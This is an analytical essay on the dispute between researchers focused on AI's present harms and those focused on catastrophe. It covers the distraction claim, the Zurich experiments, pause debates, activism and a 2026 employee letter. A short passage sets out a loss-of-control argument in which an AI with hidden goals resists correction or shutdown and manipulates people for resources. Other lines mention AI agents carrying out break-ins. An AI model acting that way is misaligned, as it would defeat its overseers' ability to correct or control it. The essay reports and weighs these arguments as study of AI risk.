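Some critics of the focus on extinction object that estimates of the chance of superintelligence come from expert opinion, whereas a gambler can learn the odds of a coin toss by repeating it. They also argue that anyone who relies on such estimates and counts future generations will always put extinction first, however speculative the danger.

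Expected-value calculations also have no obvious place for rights. If an algorithm wrongly cuts off a disabled man's benefits, gains to other people do not cancel his complaint against the government. Loi and colleagues add that such calculations favour dangers with simple causes. They describe another route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against threats to everyone's survival. They consider this about as plausible as AI escaping human control, but concede that the suspected bias towards simple causes needs empirical research.

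Those who focus on present harms also argue that warnings about superintelligence suit AI companies. In their view, the companies keep making profits if the technology stays under control, and profits won't matter if it doesn't, whereas rules on products already on sale cost them money now. This may explain why a company tolerates the warnings, but not why many people with no stake in an AI company believe them.

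Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who audits AI systems, doubts the warnings of catastrophe for a more technical reason. She and three colleagues argued in 2022 that many systems in use don't do what their makers claim, whereas people who fear losing control of AI assume that it works very well. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 weaken this argument as a reply to worries about the most advanced models, but it still applies to much of the software that police forces, employers and benefit offices buy.

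### The case for preventing catastrophe first

If everyone alive had a one-in-ten chance of dying because of AI within a few decades, almost any moral view would make preventing that a priority, even one that gave no weight to distant generations. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The article was a reply to the journal *Nature*, whose editors had urged readers in June 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

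The principle matters only if the disaster is likely enough. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, outline two ways it could happen. One is misuse: researchers have shown that an AI system for designing medicines could instead generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. The other is loss of control, for which the argument runs roughly as follows:

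1. Developers can't fully specify what they want from an AI system, so its goals may differ from theirs in ways they don't notice.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, acquires resources and prevents changes to its goals.
3. A system that is good at AI research could improve itself repeatedly and soon surpass human abilities.
4. When people discover the mistake and try to correct it or shut the system down, it may resist, and by then it may be able to succeed.

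Critics dispute several of these steps. The psychologist Steven Pinker responds to the threat of an all-powerful malevolent computer with "don't build one". Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to preserve people because it would need them to supply its electricity and chips. They also argue that people would have many opportunities to intervene before anyone had automated the whole economy.

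Swoboda and colleagues reply that a system better than people at planning and persuasion could manipulate them to obtain resources, so people can reliably intervene only before it exists. This reply assumes abilities that the critics doubt, but it explains why the catastrophic-risk camp wants rules before such a system has harmed anyone.

The two sides also disagree about what evidence should count. The present-harms camp wants documented cases, but if a catastrophe can happen only once, no case could be documented in time to prevent it.

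### How the disagreement became personal

Some of the bitterness goes back to a dispute at Google. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, then a Google employee, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It warned about the models' energy use, the prejudices in their training data, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. Google's managers objected to the paper, and Gebru's employment ended. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Her colleague Margaret Mitchell lost her job soon afterwards.

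In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to support a claim about AI with "human-competitive intelligence". The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, objected that it was about language models, not hypothetical systems of that kind. In a joint statement, she, Timnit Gebru and two other co-authors agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as labels for synthetic media, but said that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these requests. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

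Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google made the quarrel worse. When CNN asked him about Gebru's earlier protest, he said her concerns were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, who had organised protests at Google and now runs the messaging service Signal, complained that he had done little for colleagues who took risks there. At a human-rights conference that June, according to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had gone from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. She called talk of existential threats a diversion by people also investing heavily in AI companies.

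The catastrophic-risk camp also had complaints, and Eliezer Yudkowsky said that "modern small issues" had derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone, in a remark quoted in the comments on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe similar hostility in both directions. Critics attribute bad motives to the founders of AI safety research, while some of the field's supporters dismiss ethics researchers as people who deny what AI can do.

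Part of the resentment is about recognition. Gebru lost her job at Google over a warning, and two years later Hinton, who was more celebrated, got front-page coverage for leaving the company with a different warning. She could have shared all of Hinton's fears and still been angry about that, so better evidence about AI won't settle this part of the dispute.

### The distraction claim

The claim that fears of future catastrophe distract from AI's present harms is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in 2016 that misplaced fears about AI could draw effort away from its existing problems. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), experts said that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract people from "the pressing issues of the day".

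In the summer of 2023 many people began to repeat the claim that warnings of future catastrophe distract from present harms. Meredith Whittaker said that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini said that minimising existing harms diverted resources and "legislative attention". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges. Meta had its own reasons to oppose rules on advanced models, so the distraction claim can serve a company's interests as well as a warning of extinction can.

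Most people who made the claim offered no evidence for it. Stated in full, it is a chain of causes:

attention is finite → extinction talk takes some of it → people care less about present harms → those harms get less money and fewer laws

The first link is sound. Richards and his colleagues point out that institutions, like people, have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. But a limit on total attention doesn't fix the amount that goes to AI. Suppose a legislative committee holds 40 hearings a year, two of them on AI and both about present harms. After a warning of extinction, it holds five on AI, three of them about present harms. The share of AI hearings about present harms has fallen from 100 to 60 per cent, but their number has risen from two to three. The additional AI hearings have replaced hearings on other subjects, perhaps shipping.

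Swoboda and colleagues broke the claim down differently, into four effects. Talk about extinction is said to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate the debate, help companies steer discussion towards future risks, and lead politicians to legislate for future systems. They found little evidence for any of these effects. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They concede that some distraction is possible, because a rule that removes prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

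### Three experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 in the United States on 1 February, 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June.

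Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits, each in five headlines with short introductions. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

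As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is correct, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
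|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

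Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, narrowly missed significance. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it, and its reported figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely in either impact or likelihood. But that experiment had no British participants, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

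This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people think present harms are less serious. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

The design is less suited to detecting competition for attention. Someone can rate both dangers ten out of ten and still have time to write to a legislator about only one. Questions that make people rank the dangers would measure this competition better. The first two experiments included some, but the article focuses on the ratings. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage.

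*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the finding "rather definitive", which is too strong. Emma Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

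An analysis posted online in late 2023 used evidence other than a survey to look for signs that warnings of catastrophe had distracted from present harms. It compared interest in the present-harms camp before and after the warnings of that spring. Its author, who works in AI governance but said he was writing in a personal capacity, describes himself as closer to the catastrophic-risk camp.

Google searches for most of the camp's organisations and advocates were at least as common after the warnings as before. The author then tried to isolate the effect of interest in extinction. Interest in AI as a whole could raise searches for both extinction and bias, so he adjusted for it, using data from January 2022 onwards. He expressed the results in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for each term usually vary.

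| Search topic | Estimated effect of a one-unit rise in searches about extinction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

For ten of the 14 topics he tested, including algorithmic bias, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Of the other four, shown in the table, two rose and two fell. He named copyright as the only topic that may have fallen, but his interval for "AI ethics" also lies just below zero.

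The pattern may mean that the warnings drew attention to the critics but not to the subjects they work on, such as biased hiring software. Bender, Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time, possibly because reporters wanted someone to answer Hinton.

The estimates are weak, as their author admits. They are correct only if nothing except general interest in AI affected both searches about extinction and searches about the other topic. A widely reported Senate hearing that covered both topics would violate that assumption. Also, most people who search for "copyright" probably aren't thinking about AI.

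The Ford Foundation's August 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was almost four times its 2021 grant, measured per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. These grants make it unlikely that the warnings caused an immediate collapse in funding. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided before the warnings appeared. It might also have given more, or less, without them.

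Funding for the catastrophic-risk camp has grown much faster since then, so the present-harms camp's share of the total has probably fallen while its income has risen, as with the committee's hearings. This counts as distraction only if the new money would otherwise have gone to present harms. Much of it comes from donors who choose causes by expected value and might otherwise have spent it on pandemics or malaria.

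### What happened to legislators' time

The last step in the argument, that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms, matters most to governments and has the least evidence. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and election interference, and President Biden's executive order addressed both present harms and catastrophic risks. Officials therefore hadn't forgotten present harms. But introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time, and nobody knows what members would have introduced without the talk of extinction.

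The British summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the distraction claim. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects closely related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they weren't belittling other harms, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better. That division of labour is reasonable if ministers give the other processes comparable attention, but those processes don't each get a summit hosted by a prime minister.

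According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords found fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The article argues that neither a focus on extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to poorer countries.

Hoes and Gilardi measured the opinions of survey participants, and the 2023 analysis measured searches, followers and grants. Neither can show how a committee chair would otherwise have spent their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the Zurich experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented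 harms less visible.

Researchers could test whether warnings about extinction affect interest in present harms. They could send such a warning to a random selection of state legislators' offices, invite every office to a briefing on biased algorithms, and compare attendance between offices that received the warning and those that didn't. Schiff and Schiff used much the same method in 2021 to compare other messages. Hearing records would also be useful if someone counted the hours spent on each harm.

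Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, once believed the distraction claim but has since said he was wrong. He separates its effect on individual opinion, which the Zurich experiments studied, from its effect on the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks neither fear has come true since Biden's order, and that the two camps have benefited from each other "despite their general unwillingness to work together". His view carries some weight because he once held the opposite one, but it is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

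*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the reverse accusation, that concern about "ethics" has damaged the case for preventing extinction because the Trump administration and many in Congress now associate the word "safety" with ethics. That may be why the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, but a simpler explanation is that they were competing for AI investment and wanted to sound less cautious.

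### Proposals for cooperation

Scholars were trying to reconcile the two camps well before 2023. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that the division between "presentists" and "futurists" mattered less than the one between researchers who build AI out of intellectual curiosity and those who build it to benefit society. Both camps want more researchers of the second kind, he wrote, so they could promote the same professional norms, technical research and policies, usually with an emphasis on existing AI because policymakers are more interested in it.

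*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same rule for different reasons and leave those reasons unsettled. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent.

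An AI audit law could work the same way. One legislator might vote for it to expose discrimination and another to find out whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, without either having to persuade the other.

Stix and Maas support their proposal with three historical cases. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public about what the technology could do, and arguably lost a chance to influence policy. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, set shared standards for recombinant DNA experiments. Scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. The cases are suggestive, but three selected examples can't establish a rule, and the treaty also suited both superpowers.

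They also warned that policymakers may treat divided experts as just another set of interest groups. They expected AI policy to become harder to influence as public perceptions and companies' interests became entrenched. Lobbying and campaign spending over the next five years fit that expectation fairly well.

After the quarrels of 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed separating the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk. Someone could then accept that AI might help to make a biological weapon while objecting to how a company uses that risk in its lobbying. The advice is sensible, but the people most involved in the dispute have the least reason to follow it.

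Another approach is to show that present harms and future catastrophe are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make catastrophes more likely by damaging the politics and institutions that societies need to deal with them. AlgorithmWatch makes much the same argument when it links violated rights to failed cooperation. If this is right, a donor who cares only about human survival has a reason to fund work on surveillance or disinformation. The strength of that reason is unclear, because the 2022 paper describes possible mechanisms and leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work.

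Loi and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think genuine dialogue is impossible as long as the catastrophic-risk camp places overwhelming value on preventing unlikely extinctions. An incompletely theorized agreement largely avoids this objection, because it requires no dialogue about values. The difficulty comes later, because an audit law needs a budget and a list of things to test, and whoever writes the list has to divide the auditors' time between discrimination and pathogens.

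### How far the two research communities work together

Joint proposals are easier to write if researchers who study present harms and those who study future catastrophe know one another's work. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics. They then mapped who wrote papers with whom among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two.

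Roytburg and Miller found that both authors belonged to the same field in 83.1 per cent of the collaborations they counted. Random pairing of two groups of similar size would give about 50 per cent, so the separation is real. It is less complete than one might infer from the 83.1 per cent, because 51 per cent of these authors had work in both fields or on both subjects. The reported percentages fit a calculation with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the authors with mixed work or assigned each to one group.

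Roytburg and Miller also describe the connections between the fields as fragile. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the network as a whole rather than the divide. A stronger result is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

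Co-authorship records don't show when researchers read and answer each other's work without collaborating. To look for such exchanges, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers and sorted all but 19 by how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined that field's concerns with its own.

| Attitude to the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Little or no discussion of it | 95.4% of the total |
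| Both fields' concerns side by side, without real discussion | 72 |
| Serious discussion and an attempt to combine them | 59 |
| Outright rejection of its approach | 32 |

Three-quarters of the ethics papers did not mention AI safety, and 60 per cent of the safety papers did not mention AI ethics. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field outright (1.48 per cent against 0.34 per cent). Both rates are low, so open hostility is rare in research papers, even if it was common in the press in 2023.

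Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the largest group "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage. That infers too much from silence, since a paper on errors in medical software has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence, and most specialists ignore most neighbouring subjects. A language model did the sorting, and the two researchers at first agreed with it only moderately. Agreement improved after they read its explanations and revised some of their own judgements, so the final agreement is less independent than it looks.

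The 59 papers that combine AI safety and AI ethics give some idea of where cooperation is practical. About three in ten deal with moral reasoning, often by applying a safety researcher's training method to an ethicist's question about whose values a model should follow. None deals with making models robust against attack. Both fields also study audits, transparency and weak governance, which are closer to what a legislature could put in a bill.

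### Joint action since 2023

Researchers have founded an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name refers to both camps. Roytburg and Miller presented their findings to the association as an example of the cooperation they want, but noted that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Advocacy organisations have cooperated mostly on particular demands. The Future of Life Institute works with human-rights groups against autonomous weapons, and it has taken up AI companions, which already harm people. In 2025 groups from both camps opposed a proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, which would have removed rules that each of them wanted. These efforts look much like the agreements that Stix and Maas recommended, since groups could join them without changing their views on extinction.

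Biden's executive order is a weaker example of cooperation. Both camps gained from it, but according to Narayanan they didn't work together, and officials could satisfy them by giving each its own sections. A legislature with time for only one AI bill can't always do that. Nobody appears to have counted how often organisations from the two camps sign the same letters or testify for the same bills, which would measure political cooperation better than the papers their researchers write.

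## Disputes among those who fear catastrophe

Members of the catastrophic-risk camp also disagree with one another about whether governments should halt the development of advanced AI or regulate it, whether companies that say they are cautious are allies or the cause of the danger, and whether advocates should work quietly with officials or campaign in public. The answers often go together, since someone who wants a halt has little reason to trust a company that won't stop. But many people take positions from both sides. The Future of Life Institute, for example, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence and also lobbies for ordinary legislation.

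### Halting development or regulating it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI, a protest and lobbying group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, both want an international halt. They treat the camp's usual warning, that a mistake might be impossible to correct, as a reason to stop rather than to add safeguards. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a six-month pause was far too little and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

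In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also doubts that a halt would last forever. She compares refusing to stop out of that fear to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put out the flames in case you never get warm again.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic represents those who want rules but not a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

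People who want a halt disagree about who should stop first. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks opponents who overlook this disagreement. The supporter keeps proposing a verifiable agreement between the United States and China, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead if America paused alone. Other advocates do want conscientious companies and their employees to stop without waiting for anyone. Alexander attacked this position in November 2026, calling it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He supports a negotiated pause, but fears that if careful developers stop first and negotiations fail, careless ones will be left to build AI.

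Geoffrey Irving, whose new organisation received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if no other company follows. He admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, which companies aren't used to doing.

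### Companies as allies or as the cause

People who fear catastrophe from AI helped create the companies they now argue about. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Each new company had leaders who took the danger seriously, but it also became another competitor in AI development.

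Amodei calls his defence the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a careful practice, and some recruits join because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that the hiring effect is real. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he calls Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate" and says the company also draws others into a race to superintelligence.

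Whether a careful company should stop depends on two guesses, which a simple calculation can separate:

risk if it stops = p × risk under a general pause + (1 − p) × risk if the others race on without it

Here p is the chance that the company's decision leads to a general pause. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25 per cent if the company stays in the race and 5 per cent if everyone pauses.

| Risk if the others race on without it (invented figures) | p needed to justify stopping |
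|---|---|
| 26% | About 5% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 35% | About 33% |

If the company's care makes hardly any difference, as in the top row, even a small chance that others will follow its example justifies stopping. The company should probably continue if its care makes a large difference.

People don't agree on any of these figures. In an exchange reproduced in Zvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent. He thought a really good effort by one country, without an international deal, would have at least a 90 per cent chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, found it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of 6 to 12 months to be enough, but neither could show that the other was wrong.

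### The grant to OpenAI

The longest-running quarrel over companies concerns a grant that Open Philanthropy made in March 2017. It awarded $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the partnership to do more good than the money, because the partnership would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

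Critics say the grant helped start the race the camp fears. Defenders say OpenAI would have grown anyway and that it was better to have a cautious person on the board.

The funding figures could support either view. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was small compared with the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. But OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit, so the grant made up nearly a quarter of the total. The grant may have helped to keep OpenAI growing until Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, unless another donor would have given the money anyway, in which case it made little difference to OpenAI's growth.

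The board seat is just as hard to judge. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days and she left. A defender of the grant can argue that without it nobody on the board would have tried to restrain him. A critic can answer that the attempt failed, and that for six years the connection had given OpenAI a reputation for caution that helped it recruit.

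Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and even that counts in favor of the grant if Anthropic makes AI safer, but against it if Anthropic has sped up the AI race. People therefore judge the grant by their existing view of AI companies, so they can't use it to test that view.

Grantmakers can learn little even from this past decision. The sums, dates and votes are public, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have become without Open Philanthropy.

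### Working quietly or campaigning in public

Advocates who prefer to work quietly expect officials to dismiss anyone who starts by warning of extinction. Like some funders, they also fear that a public campaign would make AI a partisan issue. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) describes one example, a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil-society groups. Most of the groups had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, but the submission named no specific risk. They wanted it to help them gain access to officials, and worried that an official who disagreed about one danger would stop reading.

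CeSIA, a French think tank whose head wrote the essay, declined to sign after two weeks of hesitation. The essay calls the other groups' choice defensible and says there is still a case for holding back in some first meetings, but argues that officials will never take catastrophe seriously if the people who fear it won't mention it. By its count, 40 current members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and only about three would push for safety even if doing so hurt them. CeSIA also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found "cyber" in 518, biological risk in 32 and "takeover" in one.

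These counts show that few groups mention catastrophe, but they don't show that officials would respond well if more did. A search for "takeover" would also miss a group that wrote about losing control. The author runs an organisation that does the kind of work the essay recommends, and admits this conflict of interest.

Public campaigners struggle to get people to turn up. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Activists called another protest at Anthropic for the day its shares began trading that November, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

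Some insiders think the campaigners do harm. In January 2026 Amodei criticised people who discussed AI risk in "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi took Amodei to be blaming the most worried people for the backlash against AI safety and called that account false, though neither offered a way to test it.

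### The radical flank effect

Sociologists have studied a general version of this argument as the "radical flank effect", the change that a movement's radicals cause in support for its moderates. The effect is negative if people judge the whole movement by its radicals, and positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or frighten officials into dealing with the moderates.

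Each version has some evidence to support it. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate American civil-rights organisations rose as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that people who read about extreme protest tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, became less supportive of the movement that used them.

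*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, on how a radical faction affects support for a moderate one. One experiment concerned animal rights and the other climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description never changed, and another faction of the same movement. The experiments varied that faction's aims and tactics separately, so a group with drastic aims might use ordinary methods, or the reverse.

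Radical tactics, such as destroying property or using violence, increased support for the moderate group, but radical aims did not. The data supported the explanation that the moderates seemed less radical next to a faction with extreme tactics, so participants identified with them more.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. A team that included Simpson surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, though the survey can't rule out other causes for the increased support.

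The finding probably does not apply to PauseAI in the way its supporters might hope. PauseAI has radical aims but relies on lawful protest and lobbying, and in the experiments a group like that did not help the moderates. The results apply better to Stop AI, a separate group whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, but they may not fully hold there either. Most people already knew something about animal rights and climate change, and could tell one kind of activist from another. But many have never heard of any AI safety group, so they may take the first one they see as typical, which would make the negative effect more likely.

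The experiments also measured public support, not officials' decisions, so PauseAI might still help moderates by demanding so much that a legislator regards an audit law as a compromise. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on AI activism. Researchers could easily adapt Simpson and colleagues' design by describing a group that wants audits, either alone or alongside a group that lobbies for a halt or one that blocks offices.

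### Violence and its political use

Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his bag with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction, and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Within two days police arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house, but they reportedly had no link to the 20-year-old.

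An earlier scare came in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a group that says it is committed to non-violence.

In the experiments, violence by one faction helped the moderates, but that gives little reason to expect the same here, because participants read about two clearly separate groups, whereas the suspect had posted on a moderate group's own server. An attack also lets opponents argue that talk of extinction encourages murder. Transformer similarly observes that a young man who believes superintelligence will kill everyone might see burning down an executive's house as the lesser evil. Yet many social media users with no apparent tie to the camp cheered the attack, so anger at AI companies doesn't come only from fear of extinction.

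Evidence that the attack changed any official decision is hard to find. When opponents tried to discredit AI safety advocates that October, they mainly targeted effective altruism, according to Zvi in *AI #189*. Opponents can use that form of guilt by association even when no one has been violent.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The number of signatories soon reached 1,224. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request.

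Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count of signatures from shortly after publication.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff listed on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The great majority of employees hadn't signed, though the signatories included a much larger share of the best-known researchers.

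They agreed that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They also agreed that the world lacks the means to slow down together. But they didn't mention extinction or say whether to slow down now, what evidence should trigger a slowdown, who would decide, or whether "pacing" could include stopping.

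Zvi thought these omissions were deliberate and wise, because they let people sign for different reasons. One OpenAI signatory, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another wrote that they were not in favour of stopping. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of incompletely theorized agreement for the dispute between the two camps, and here it worked among people in the same camp. But the omissions also left the government without a proposal it could put straight into a bill.

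Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Yudkowsky, went through the text clause by clause. He was glad it existed and praised its frankness about automated research, but called it "softpedaling". He argued that security measures and oversight would be futile once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before then. Zvi also preferred that wording, but thought many of the signatories would not have signed a text with the word "stop" in it.

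When the request reached Washington, the Trump administration had, according to Fortune (2026), spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models with few clear rules, and had kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks. These actions showed that the administration was willing to intervene, but not that it wanted an international agreement.

### Amodei's call to slow down

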